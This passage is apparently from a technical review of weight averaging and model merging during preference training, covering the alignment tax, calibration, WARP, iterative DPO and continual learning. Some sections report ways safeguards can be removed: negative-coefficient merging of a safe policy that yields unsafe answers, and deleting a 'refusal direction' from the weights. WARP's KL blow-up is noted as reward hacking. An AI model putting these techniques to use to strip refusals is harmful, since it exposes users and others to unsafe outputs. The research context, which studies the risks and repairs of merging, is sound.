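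The method was less precise on a larger model. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), subtracting a plain task vector from Llama 2 7B did not reduce toxicity effectively and damaged reasoning and general knowledge, because the vector also contained changes that other skills share. The researchers took seven other models fine-tuned on unrelated material, such as physics books and Roman novels, and removed from the toxic vector whatever it shared with their task vectors. Subtracting the remainder reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the control tasks.

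Developers should therefore isolate the behaviour before subtracting it. Subtracting the old stage's entire task vector to stop the assistant refusing dose questions would also remove its refusal to help with the neighbour's wifi. The approach in *Correctness vs Efficiency* suggests a more selective method. The developer could train two policies from the same starting point, on data that differ only in which dose answer annotators prefer, and use the difference between their weights. The side effects can still be substantial. In that study, suppressing slow programs also produced more wrong answers.

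A negative coefficient can remove safeguards as well as faults. Shi and colleagues combined the predictions of a policy trained to be helpful and one trained to be safe. As the safe policy's share went from 0 to −4 and the helpful policy's share rose from 1 to 5, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9 and the answers remained readable. Averaging the policies' weights with the same shares produced no meaningful text. They conclude that people can get unsafe answers without training an unsafe model, because training a policy to be safe also teaches it what unsafe answers look like. This matters to developers who publish the weights of several policies so that others can merge them.

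## Experiments that average a model with its own earlier version

A developer who trains a policy in stages can average the newer version with the older one. Lowering λ, the newer version's share of the average, below 1 undoes the same fraction of the change that the latest training made to each weight. WARP, which trains in repeated rounds, includes a similar step.

The idea came from image classification, where fine-tuning a classifier on one set of images can make it worse on other kinds. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) proposed averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pre-trained ones to improve the classifier's performance on unfamiliar images.

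In most of the language model experiments, the older version had not yet had any preference training. Averaging can bring back skills such as translation, or a sensible level of confidence, but there is no earlier learned preference to recover. These experiments are therefore indirect evidence about retaining preferences. They do show how models behave when two versions from the same training run are averaged in different proportions, which is the method a developer would use to recover an old preference.

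### The alignment tax

Researchers call the loss of general skill during preference training the *alignment tax*. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured it on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the model on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and saved the result as the old model. They then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each, and the model trained on those answers.

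As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation declined, and accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. The size of the loss differed greatly between skills. Across the methods compared, reading scores ranged from roughly 11 to 18 out of 100, while common-sense accuracy stayed between about 54% and 55%, so the methods' ranking on common sense depends on differences of about one point.

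The alignment tax is an accidental loss, like the weakened refusal of the wifi request. This makes it an easier test for merging than a change of guidelines, because none of the old model's behavior has to be kept out of the merged model.

### Averaging compared with other remedies

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with several ways of limiting forgetting during training:

- stopping early, after 2, 4, 6 or 8 of the ten rounds
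- penalising the distance between the new weights and the old ones
- training only low-rank adapters
- penalising outputs that differ from the old model's

Every method reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward, so the methods were compared across the full range of trade-offs each could reach. Averaging had a better Pareto front than nearly all the others. Its advantage over early stopping matters most for developers, because early stopping takes just as little compute. The earlier two-weight example showed that early stopping can beat a merge when the two rewards have very different curvatures, but it did not beat averaging here.

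Results with PPO were similar. Raising the KL penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off. The researchers could not properly test penalties below 0.05 because the policy collapsed before reaching its highest reward.

The comparison between averaging and replay was closer. OpenLLaMA's pre-training data are public, so the researchers could mix old text into the preference training, in amounts from a quarter to four times the size of the preference data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension and worse on common sense and translation. Even the largest amount was well under 1% of the 1.2 trillion tokens of pre-training text, so it probably left out many skills. An old preference dataset is far smaller, and a developer could replay most of it, so the experiment doesn't show that averaging would retain preferences better than replay.

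Lu, Yu and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, found averaging less useful. They trained three models with DPO on about 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. They tested general skills on 12 benchmarks, and preferences on two tests in which GPT-4 judges the answers. MT-Bench gives a score up to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a percentage win rate against a reference model.

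The table gives their results for the two larger models. The last row for each model shows their own method, which merges during training and is described below.

| Model | Version | Skills average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | Before DPO | 57.3 | 6.97 | 10.7 |
| | After DPO | 58.4 | 7.18 | 11.7 |
| | Average of the two | 58.2 | 6.90 | 10.0 |
| | Merging at every step | 59.5 | 7.30 | 11.9 |
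| Llama 3, 8 billion | Before DPO | 57.7 | 7.97 | 22.9 |
| | After DPO | 58.0 | 8.04 | 24.1 |
| | Average of the two | 56.8 | 8.15 | 24.1 |
| | Merging at every step | 59.3 | 8.23 | 25.7 |

DPO did not lower either model's average skills score, so there was little loss for weight averaging to recover. Some individual skills did fall. The Qwen model's score for code-switching, which tests whether a model slips into the wrong language, dropped from 75.0 to 71.7, and averaging recovered only 0.8 points.

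The averaged Qwen model also scored lower than both of its parents on the two preference tests, and the averaged Llama model scored lower than both of its parents on general skills. The gaps are small enough that some may be noise.

The two studies' results are compatible if averaging helps mainly when the update has caused substantial forgetting. Their designs also differ, since Lin and colleagues scored preferences with a reward model and compared many values of λ, while the table above has one averaged model for each pair of parents.

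### A separate λ for each group of layers

The curvature-weighted average described earlier gives each weight its own λ, which requires billions of estimates. Lin and colleagues found that even a few coefficients, one for each block of layers, help.

One experiment split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into an input part (layers 1 to 8), a middle part (9 to 17) and an output part (18 to 26), and averaged one part at a time while keeping the new model's weights in the other two. Averaging the input part improved both the reward and the general skills, and did the same in models trained with DPO and PPO.

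Their explanation is that different tasks use similar features in a network's early layers, such as a good representation of each word. They support it with an analysis of a simplified classifier. Suppose the old and new models each rely on n features, of which n_o are the same, and each feature fails with probability p. If the two models solve similar tasks, accuracy grows with the following strength of signal:

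one model: (1 − p) × √n

average of two: (1 − p) × √2 × n / √(n + n_o)

The average is stronger by a factor of √(2n / (n + n_o)), where n is the number of features in each model and n_o is the number they share. The factor is 1.41 when the models share no features, 1.15 when they share half, and 1 when they share all. Averaging therefore helps most when two models do similar work using different features, because those features are less likely to fail together.

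If the tasks have nothing in common, the formula gives no gain or loss. The averaged classifier gives each task's answers smaller scores but ranks them in the same order. As with the weakened preferences in merged reward models, this holds only if no other feature competes.

To choose the coefficients, the researchers fix the average of the three at some λ and look for the split that gives the highest reward. Searching by reinforcement learning would be slow, so they use a substitute:

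1. The new model answers the preference-training prompts.
2. The researchers take about 2,000 answers from the 5,000 with the highest reward.
3. They adjust the three coefficients to make the merged model as likely as possible to produce those answers.

The adjustment works on three free numbers s₁, s₂ and s₃. With a_k = σ(s_k) + ε, the coefficient of part k is

λ_k = 3λ × a_k / (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)

(The published formula lacks the factor 3, which the condition on the average requires.) The constant ε limits how far the parts can differ. If ε = 1, every λ_k stays between 0.6λ and 1.5λ.

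The method needs no data from the old stage, and it beat plain averaging with all three training algorithms. But the search optimizes only the new reward, so only the fixed average protects old skills. That protection is weaker when there are more coefficients to adjust. With 6 or 9 parts instead of 3, the reward rose and reading comprehension fell, though the trade-off was still better than with plain averaging.

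Conversely, coefficients fitted to one old skill may not preserve others. The researchers gave labelled reading-comprehension examples to AdaMerging, an existing method that sets a coefficient for each of the 26 layers, but it hardly helped with common-sense questions. A developer who fits layer coefficients on old comparisons about wifi could similarly lose an old preference that those comparisons leave out.

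Lin and colleagues also tested the three-part method on two public 7-billion-parameter models, with GPT-4 judging their answers against its own on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| After three-part averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
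| After three-part averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score improved, though most only slightly. The comparison leaves out the models from before preference training, so it doesn't show what share of the forgotten skill came back. It also leaves out plain averaging, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using three coefficients rather than from averaging itself.

They recommend a coefficient of 0.2 for general use, which they say reduces forgetting without lowering the reward. In their formula this is the new model's share, so the merged model would be 80% old and would probably lose some of the reward. The advice makes more sense if 0.2 is the old model's share, which is λ = 0.8 in the convention used here. It is better to test a range of values than to copy the number.

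### Merging at every training step

Lu and colleagues concluded that a single average after training can only trade one model's abilities against the other's. Their alternative, which they call an *online merging optimizer*, changes each training step instead. It starts from the task vector that leads from the pre-trained model to the supervised one. At each step, the optimizer computes its normal update to the weights and mixes in a tiny amount of this vector:

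next weights = current weights + (1 − κ) × F(update) + κ × F(supervised task vector)

κ sets the strength of the pull. In the version called OnDARE, F keeps each entry with a fixed probability and sets the others to zero. In a second version, OnTIES, F keeps the entries with the largest magnitude, and where the update and the task vector have opposite signs, only the one with the larger magnitude is used.

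The researchers first tried merging the entire model with the supervised one at every step, but training was unstable, so they merged only the update.

Averaging moves each weight back towards its old value, and moves it further the more it has drifted. The online method instead adds the same vector regardless of the weights' current values. If preference training changes a weight that supervised training had left unchanged, the task vector is zero for that weight, so the method does not move it back. To protect an earlier preference stage, a developer could use that stage's own task vector, but the researchers did not try this.

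The pull is also very small. General skills were best at κ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which adds up to at most 0.05% of the task vector over 1,000 steps. At the strongest setting tested, the model broke down, with a skills average of 7.4 and an MT-Bench score of 1, the lowest possible. As the pull weakened, the skills average rose to 41.8 and then fell to 39.2, while MT-Bench kept rising to 4.85.

OnDARE did better than ordinary training on all three measures in all three models, with gains of 0.5 to 1.3 points on general skills. It also beat a single average on every measure in the table above.

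To test whether the timing of the merge was responsible, the researchers ran the optimizer normally for K steps before merging the accumulated change. K = 1 is the online method, and setting K to the length of the run gives one merge at the end. They tested values of K from 5 to 200 on the smallest model. MT-Bench scores dropped considerably as K grew, while general skills declined less. They conclude that frequent merging matters more for gaining reward than for preventing forgetting, so the method's advantage over a single average is weak evidence about retention.

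Online merging helped retention when the KL penalty was weak. With DPO's penalty strength at 0.1, OnTIES and ordinary training did about equally well on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At 0.001, ordinary training lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 6.97 before DPO to 6.25, while OnTIES kept it above 6.9. OnTIES also preserved general skills better.

The method has practical drawbacks that a single average avoids. The developer has to keep a second set of weights in memory throughout training and choose κ before the run. It also doesn't work with low-rank adapters unless the old model was trained with adapters too.

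### Calibration

Preference training can also make a model overconfident. A model is *calibrated* if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group b) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

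Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested three families of public models, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. For each family, they averaged the pre-trained model with the developer's instruction-following version, which had been through every stage of training after pre-training, not only preference training.

The instruction-trained models had many times higher calibration error. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, it rose from 0.02 to 0.53 on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, while their accuracy hardly changed.

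Merging restored much of the calibration. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro at λ = 0.5. The last column is calculated from the researchers' figures, and 100% would mean the merged model was as well calibrated as the pre-trained one.

| Model | Pre-trained | Instruction-trained | Merged | Lost calibration recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 27.9 | 29.8 | 30.6 | 60% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 42.4 | 39.8 | 44.1 | 53% |
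| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 49.4 | 47.8 | 51.9 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 43.6 | 43.1 | 45.5 | 78% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 32.7 | 37.7 | 36.5 | Over 100% |

All the merged models except Llama's were more accurate than both parents. The larger Gemma models gained the most, more than 4 points over the instruction-trained parent. Their best λ was around 0.4 to 0.5, and neighbouring values did nearly as well, so the gain does not come from a lucky choice of λ on the test questions. The main results used *spherical interpolation*, which follows an arc between the parents, but ordinary linear averages gave almost the same results.

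Hu and colleagues have no formal theory of why a merged model can beat both parents. They suggest that instruction training leaves a model in a narrow, overconfident minimum, and that moving back toward the earlier version takes it to a flatter region. More simply, neither parent was trained to maximise accuracy on MMLU-Pro, so there is no reason for accuracy to peak at either one.

Temperature scaling, the standard fix for overconfidence, divides a model's raw scores by a constant. This leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it can improve calibration but never accuracy, and it needs labelled examples for each task. Merging also made the answers more varied. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers that groups of people give, the best merged model scored 20.4, while the two models merged to make it scored 7.7 and 18.2. In preference training, a developer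 may want a model to express doubt, or to give a range of answers where people disagree.

### What moving back gives up

The same study measured what the model learned in the new stage and how much of it the merged models lost. The table gives the results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. MATH is a set of hard competition problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as writing at least 400 words. ToxiGen tests whether a model avoids toxic text, and a higher score means the model is safer.

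| λ | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | MATH | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pre-trained) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 16.3 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 48.5 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 55.1 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruction-trained) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

At λ = 0.5, which gave the best balance of knowledge and calibration, the model had lost about half of its ability to follow instructions. A developer who chose λ using only knowledge questions would miss this loss.

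The quadratic analysis predicts that moving from λ = 1 to 0.9 loses 1% of the new stage's gain. The loss was close to that on MATH and IFEval, at about 2%, but on ToxiGen 65% of the safety gain disappeared. At λ = 0.9, the connectivity condition requires a score of at least 82.1 on ToxiGen, and the merged model scored 58.2, almost 24 points lower. By this measure, there is a large barrier on ToxiGen, even though the same merged models lie on a smooth curve above the line on MMLU-Pro.

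The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did the same. Its ToxiGen score was 82.8 after instruction training and 58.1 at λ = 0.9, slightly lower than the pre-trained model's 60.3. On IFEval, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 73.0 after instruction training and 39.2 at λ = 0.9, where the floor would be 66.5.

Two versions of one model can therefore be connected on one test and disconnected on another. Knowledge benchmark results along the line may not apply to preferences, which were among the most fragile behaviours in this experiment, possibly because a behaviour such as avoiding toxic text depends on a threshold, as in the earlier calculation of where the refusal of a dose question flips. A small change in the weights can then switch many answers at once.

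Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk to a model whose pre-trained version is already public, because a merged model is never less safe than that version. Some of their figures contradict this, though the differences are small. The merged Qwen models scored 1 to 2.5 points lower on ToxiGen than the pre-trained one, and the merged Gemma models were up to 2.4 points more accurate than either parent on questions about hazardous subjects. The researchers advise thorough safety testing of any merged model.

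Extrapolating past the newer model (λ > 1) hurt performance more than moving back toward the earlier one. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's IFEval score fell to 58.8 at λ = 1.5 and 10.4 at λ = 2, and its MATH score fell from 55.8 to 33.9 and then 0.6. Zheng and colleagues' programming policies still performed well up to λ = 1.5, but those policies differed much less in their training than a pre-trained and an instruction-trained model do.

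### Refusals weakened by later training

Safety behaviour offers the most direct test of whether averaging can recover an older preference. When someone fine-tunes a model that was trained to refuse harmful requests for a special purpose, such as answering legal questions, its refusals often weaken, even though nothing in the new data discourages refusal. Because the original model's weights still exist, a developer could average them with the fine-tuned weights to try to restore the refusals.

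The ToxiGen results are a reason for caution, because mixing in 10% of the older parent removed most of the newer parent's safe behaviour. If refusals learned by the older parent were lost as easily, a merged model would have to be almost entirely the older model to refuse reliably, and it would lose most of the new skill. The effect may be milder in that case, because a short fine-tuning run changes the weights much less than all of instruction training does.

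*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a narrower repair that also uses the original model. It builds on evidence that refusal depends on a direction in a model's internal activity, and that removing this direction from the weights reliably disables refusals. The method finds the refusal direction in both the original and fine-tuned models, then writes the original's direction into the fine-tuned model's weight matrices, without any training.

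This moves the fine-tuned model off the straight line between the two versions, and the joint optimum in the two-weight example was also off that line. But the repair works only for a preference the developer can locate in the network. Refusal is an unusually simple behaviour, and few other preferences are likely to have such a clear direction. A preference for giving dose limits with the right warnings probably involves many directions.

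The repair could also bring back refusals that the fine-tuning removed on purpose, such as a hospital assistant's refusal to answer nurses' questions about doses.

*HyperSafe* (2026) argues that repairing a model's weights after fine-tuning may require the original aligned model and still trades safety against usefulness. Both objections apply to averaging. *HyperSafe* instead leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a separate network that restores the safe behaviour. This keeps the new skill intact, but the developer has to run and maintain two networks.

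## Experiments that merge again after every stage

Developers keep collecting comparisons and using them to update an assistant. If each update ends with a merge, the old parent is itself an average of earlier models, so each new choice of λ changes how much every earlier stage contributes to the merged model.

### How early stages fade

The running average starts as the first stage's model. If each new parent trains in parallel from the same starting model as the first, and λ is fixed at 0.5, the first stage's model makes up 1/2 of the average after the second stage, 1/4 after the third and 1/8 after the fourth. After ten merges its share is about 0.1%, which a developer with weekly rounds would reach in under three months.

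Setting λ = 1/t at stage t keeps the stages equal. The model from stage s enters with a share of 1/s, and each later merge multiplies that share by (t − 1)/t. By stage T the share is

1/s × s/(s + 1) × … × (T − 1)/T = 1/T

which does not depend on s. The table gives each stage's share after four stages.

| λ | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
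| 0.3 | 34.3% | 14.7% | 21% | 30% |
| 1/t | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

With a small fixed λ such as 0.3, the first stage keeps the largest share and the second stage the smallest, because the first model entered at full weight and the second at only 30%. A preference that only one stage taught can also fade faster than that stage's share. By the squared-strength argument for WARM, a share of 1/8 would leave such a preference at 1/64 of its strength.

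In most experiments with repeated merging, each new model is trained from the latest merged one. Averaging then scales down the newest change instead of diluting the earlier stages. This shrinks both the part of the change the developer wanted and the accidental damage to older preferences. If the new model's weight at stage t is λ = 1/t, the fourth stage contributes only a quarter of its change.

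Suppose training on each new stage would erase 40% of the wifi refusal's remaining strength, and merging reduces that loss to a fraction λ of its size. The table uses invented numbers to show the refusal's strength through three later stages.

| λ | Refusal strength after stage 4 | Share of their own changes that stages 2, 3 and 4 contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 22% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
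| 0.5 | 51% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 30%, 30%, 30% |
| 1/t | 62% | 50%, 33%, 25% |

Every merging schedule that protects the refusal also limits what the model learns in the new stages. This limit is less severe than it looks, because in the quadratic analysis a quarter of the change brings 44% of the gain in reward.

### WARP and drift over repeated rounds

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, merged after every round of reinforcement learning on Google's Gemma 7B, for five rounds. WARP stands for weight averaged rewarded policies, and it averages weights at three points in each round:

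1. Two policies start from the same model and train on the same reward model, with the prompts in different orders. The KL penalty compares each policy with a moving average of its own weights instead of with the starting model. After every training step, this average takes on 1% of the policy's current weights.
2. Spherical interpolation combines the two trained policies into one.
3. A linear average combines that policy with the round's starting model, at λ = 0.3. The next round starts from the result.

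The moving average serves only as an anchor during training. The starting model's direct share of it falls to 37% after 100 steps and below 0.01% after 1,000, while each run lasts 5,000 to 9,000 steps. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy moves much more than how far it ends up from the starting model, so keeping the policy close to that model depends mostly on the third step.

The looser anchor allowed higher rewards. With a fixed anchor and the same penalty strength, the reward levelled off early, at about −0.62. With a penalty a tenth as strong, it levelled off at about −0.46, still below the reward with the moving anchor. With no penalty, the reward rose sharply, but the KL divergence reached the researchers' cut-off of 200 within about 1,000 steps, which they interpreted as reward hacking.

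In the second step, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the two policies' task vectors and Ω the angle between them. For each layer, with an equal share for each policy,

merged = start + [ sin(Ω/2) / sin Ω ] × (δ₁ + δ₂)

Ramé and colleagues found that Ω was close to 90 degrees, even though both policies had the same starting point and the same reward. An ordinary average of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 71% as long as either one, so it pulls the merged model back towards the start. Spherical interpolation multiplies each vector by 0.71 instead of 0.5, which restores the length. It gave higher rewards and a slightly higher KL divergence than the ordinary average.

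The angle also made a published formula for the third step unusable. The formula sets λ to 2 cos Ω / (1 + cos Ω), which is zero for perpendicular vectors and would discard the training. The researchers chose λ = 0.3 by trying several values.

Reducing λ in the third step lowered the KL divergence proportionally more than it lowered the reward. The resulting models had better trade-offs between reward and KL divergence than any point along the two training runs. Even at low KL divergence, training for longer and then reducing λ gave better models than stopping early, as in the alignment tax experiments.

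The researchers compared each round's policy with two Mistral models and Mixtral 8x7B. In the table, a judgement of "slightly better" scores 0.5, "better" scores 1 and "much better" scores 1.5, with negative scores for losses.

| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One policy with a moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
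| WARP, round 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

More than half of the gain over a single policy came in the first round, and the scores stalled after the third. The three rounds, with two policies in each, took 46,000 training steps in total, about five times as many as one 9,000-step run, so part of the gain may come from the additional training. The round-3 model also beat Gemma 7B 1.1 on school mathematics (66.8 against 55.6) and on a coding test (45.4 against 39.0), but Google trained that model separately, so these differences do not isolate the effect of merging.

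WARP used the same reward model in all five rounds, so no round added or withdrew a preference. It therefore tests whether repeated merging limits a policy's drift during training on one fixed objective, and it measures forgetting as the policy's KL divergence from the original supervised model.

The earlier dose example shows what could happen when preferences change. Suppose the developer repeats WARP's third step with the same new medical data, and training reaches the same new parent every time. That parent's share of the merged model after successive rounds is 30%, 51%, 66%, 76%, 83% and 88%. In the example, the assistant began answering dose questions at a share of 67% and stopped refusing the wifi request just above 83%. It would therefore keep refusing dose questions for three rounds, handle both requests correctly in the fourth and (barely) the fifth, and start helping with the wifi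 in the sixth. Under these assumptions, a small λ slows the loss of old preferences but does not stop it if the developer keeps training on the same new data.

### Learned shares in iterative DPO

Some developers run repeated rounds of DPO instead of reinforcement learning. After each round, the policy writes new answers, a judge turns them into pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the next round trains on them. The reference model is usually the previous round's policy, so any errors that policy has learned carry over.

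In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) replaced this reference with a weighted average of every policy so far, including the supervised starting model. They tested it on Llama 3.2 3B over three rounds, using the helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF and then the policy's own answers. A separate 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled those answers, and the researchers swapped 10% of the labels at random to imitate careless annotators.

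The method learns one number w_t for each saved policy while all the policies' weights stay frozen. The shares are

α_t = exp(w_t) / Σ exp(w_s)

so they are positive and add up to 1. Fu and Xue adjust them to make the merged model favour the preferred answers as strongly as possible. Left alone, this tends to put nearly all the weight on one policy, so they add a bonus for spreading the shares out. With no bonus the final policy won 63.0% of comparisons against the supervised model's answers. With a moderate bonus it won 68.4%, and with a large one, which made the shares almost equal, 64.8%.

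The table gives these win rates, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. The last column uses prompts from UltraFeedback, which the training did not include.

| Reference for the next round | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy | 61.5 | 59.7 | 51.1 |
| Simple average of past policies | 62.4 | 63.7 | 57.2 |
| Learned average of past policies | 62.9 | 68.4 | 58.7 |

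Ordinary iterative DPO peaked in the second round and then declined, especially on unfamiliar prompts. The simple average alone prevented the decline. Learned shares added almost five points on familiar prompts but only 1.5 on unfamiliar ones.

Label noise seems to cause the late decline. With clean labels, ordinary iterative DPO kept improving, from 58.2% to 62.0% and then 63.9%, though the learned reference still did better, at 70.8%. With 30% of the labels swapped, the learned reference reached 58.9% and ordinary iterative DPO 53.2%. With half of them swapped, the labels carried no information, and both methods stayed near 50%.

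Fu and Xue use the merged model only as an anchor and deploy the third round's policy as it comes out of training, so their result does not show how an averaged policy would perform. The goal also stayed the same across rounds. If the later comparisons came from new guidelines, fitting each policy's share of the merge to them would favour the policies that already agreed with those guidelines. A developer who wanted the shares to preserve the wifi refusal would have to fit them to old comparisons as well.

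### Retention when the tasks change

Experiments on sequences of different tasks measure forgetting more directly, though their labels are correct answers instead of human preferences. Averaging after each task goes back at least to incremental moment matching, a 2017 method for image classifiers. One version took a plain average of the networks trained on successive tasks, and the other weighted the average by curvature, based on Fisher information. The method also changed training, for example by starting each network from the previous one, because networks trained without such measures were often too far apart to average.

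Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Merge then Realign*, applied the λ = 1/t rule to a language model that learned to handle images, video, audio and 3D point clouds one after another. Their system, MERA, has a shared language model based on Llama 3 8B. Each kind of input has its own encoder and a connector, a small network that translates the encoder's output for the language model. Each new parent starts from the previous model. MERA averages only the shared language model, then freezes it and retrains the connectors on a small sample of data from all the tasks so far.

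The researchers scored each earlier task against a separate model trained on that task alone, where 100% means no loss. The table shows these scores averaged over all training stages, for the order given above and its reverse.

| Method | Original order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 59.8% | 49.0% |
| Replaying 10% of old data | 77.5% | 51.9% |
| Merging only | 90.3% | 70.0% |
| Retraining connectors only | 87.9% | 71.9% |
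| Merging, then retraining connectors | 101.0% | 93.4% |

Merging alone beat replay in both orders. Much of the remaining loss came from connectors that no longer matched the language model. Retraining them on 10% of the data brought total training time to about 15% more than fine-tuning on new data only. The gap to joint training is unknown because the researchers compared MERA with four single-task specialists, not with one model trained on all the tasks.

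Separate connectors help MERA retain what it learns from each task. When it averages in the fourth task at λ = 1/4, the language model keeps only a quarter of the change from training on that task, but the task's connector stays whole. A preference for giving dose limits has no connector, so it has to be retained in the shared weights. The nearest equivalent in a reward model is the scoring layer, which a developer could refit on a small mixture of old and new comparisons after merging.

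### The gap to joint training

In *Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models via Aligned Model Merging*, Sokar, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) trained PaliGemma, Google's open vision-language model, on six sets of questions about images, in three different orders. For each task, they copied the current adapter, trained the copy and averaged it equally with the original. Starting each copy from the merged adapter worked better than starting afresh. They also tested a jointly trained model.

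The paper's own method, PAM, also reduces conflicts while the copy trains. At regular intervals, it compares the copy with the half of the old adapter's weights that have the largest magnitudes, and resets the copy's weight wherever the signs are opposite. The paper also combines PAM with TALL, an existing technique that tries to locate the weights each task needs and merge only those.

| Method | Accuracy on a task just after training | After the merge | Later change | Final accuracy |
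|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 76.3 | – | −39.5 | 43.4 |
| Plain average | 76.3 | 66.0 | −22.4 | 47.4 |
| PAM | 76.3 | 66.1 | −19.5 | 49.9 |
| TALL and PAM | 76.3 | 59.7 | −9.3 | 52.0 |
| Joint training | – | – | – | 73.9 |

Plain averaging cut later forgetting from 39.5 points to 22.4 but raised final accuracy by only 4 points, because each merge immediately lowered accuracy on the task the model had just learned by about 10 points (third column). The forgetting score doesn't include that loss, so a method can score well on forgetting by learning less in the first place. The combination of TALL and PAM had the least forgetting but also lost the most at the moment of merging.

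Plain averaging closed 13% of the gap between training on new data only and joint training, PAM closed 21%, and the combination closed 28%. Averaging also made the outcome more predictable. Final accuracy varied by less than half a point between task orders with plain averaging, compared with about 8 points when the model trained on new data only.

### Selecting weights instead of averaging them

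MagMax, a merging method from 2024, avoids shrinking the weight changes. The developer trains on the tasks in sequence, saves the model after each one, and subtracts the pre-trained weights from each saved model to get its task vector. For each weight, MagMax keeps only the entry with the largest magnitude across these vectors.

MagMax gives the developer no direct control over which task's changes are kept. Hiroshima, Uchida and Shirakawa (2026) point out in *Tunable MAGMAX* that the last task supplied more than 40% of the merged entries in the original MagMax experiments. They give each task a budget, which fixes how many weights it may supply. The algorithm starts with the last task and works backwards. It assigns each task the weights where that task's change is larger than any earlier task's, and if there are more of these than the budget allows, it keeps a random selection. A second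 pass and a final random assignment allocate the remaining weights.

In one test, each task had twice the budget of the task after it, so with five tasks the first supplies 52% of the weights and the last 3%. On sequences of 5, 20 and 50 tasks built from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, these budgets gave higher accuracy on the first task than ordinary MagMax. Reversing them gave equal or better accuracy on the last task. Changing the budgets after training can therefore favour any stage, much as changing λ does for two parents.

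Hiroshima and colleagues also set the budgets automatically from the labels in a small sample of the data the model would be used on. On test sets mixing two or three of the 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, this averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 77% for both ordinary MagMax and plain sequential training. On five tasks from ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, ordinary MagMax and the label-based budgets both averaged 85%, and sequential training averaged 84%. There was little forgetting on these tasks for merging to repair, and without a jointly trained baseline it is unclear how much accuracy could still be gained.

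### What storing past models is worth

Repeated averaging needs only the latest merged model, while MagMax and several other methods work best when every earlier model is available. In *Revitalizing the Beginning*, Wang and Deng (2026) measured how accuracy changes when the earlier models are discarded. On ten tasks from ImageNet-R, it fell from 83.3% to 80.1% for MagMax, from 82.9% to 79.5% for TIES and from 83.3% to 77.1% for Model Stock, another merging method.

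They also found that the merged models had high loss on the newest task and were slow to learn the next one, because the gradients hardly changed direction as training began. Their method, trajectory regularised merging, looks for a better point using only the latest models and the pre-trained weights:

merged vector = (1 − λ) × old vector + λ × new vector + β × P

The vectors are task vectors, and P is a random direction perpendicular to the line between the parents. The method searches for the λ and β that best combine high accuracy, internal activations close to the midpoint of the two parents' activations, and large gradients, so that the model can keep learning. It measures all three on the new task's data.

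Searching along the line alone gave 79.8% on ten ImageNet-R tasks, and adding the direction P raised this to 83.2%. The best solution in the two-weight example was also off the line, though there a single random direction was enough to improve the result. The full method only matched MagMax, which kept past models and reached 83.3%. Storing old weights takes disk space but no training time, so a developer who has all the earlier versions can keep them.

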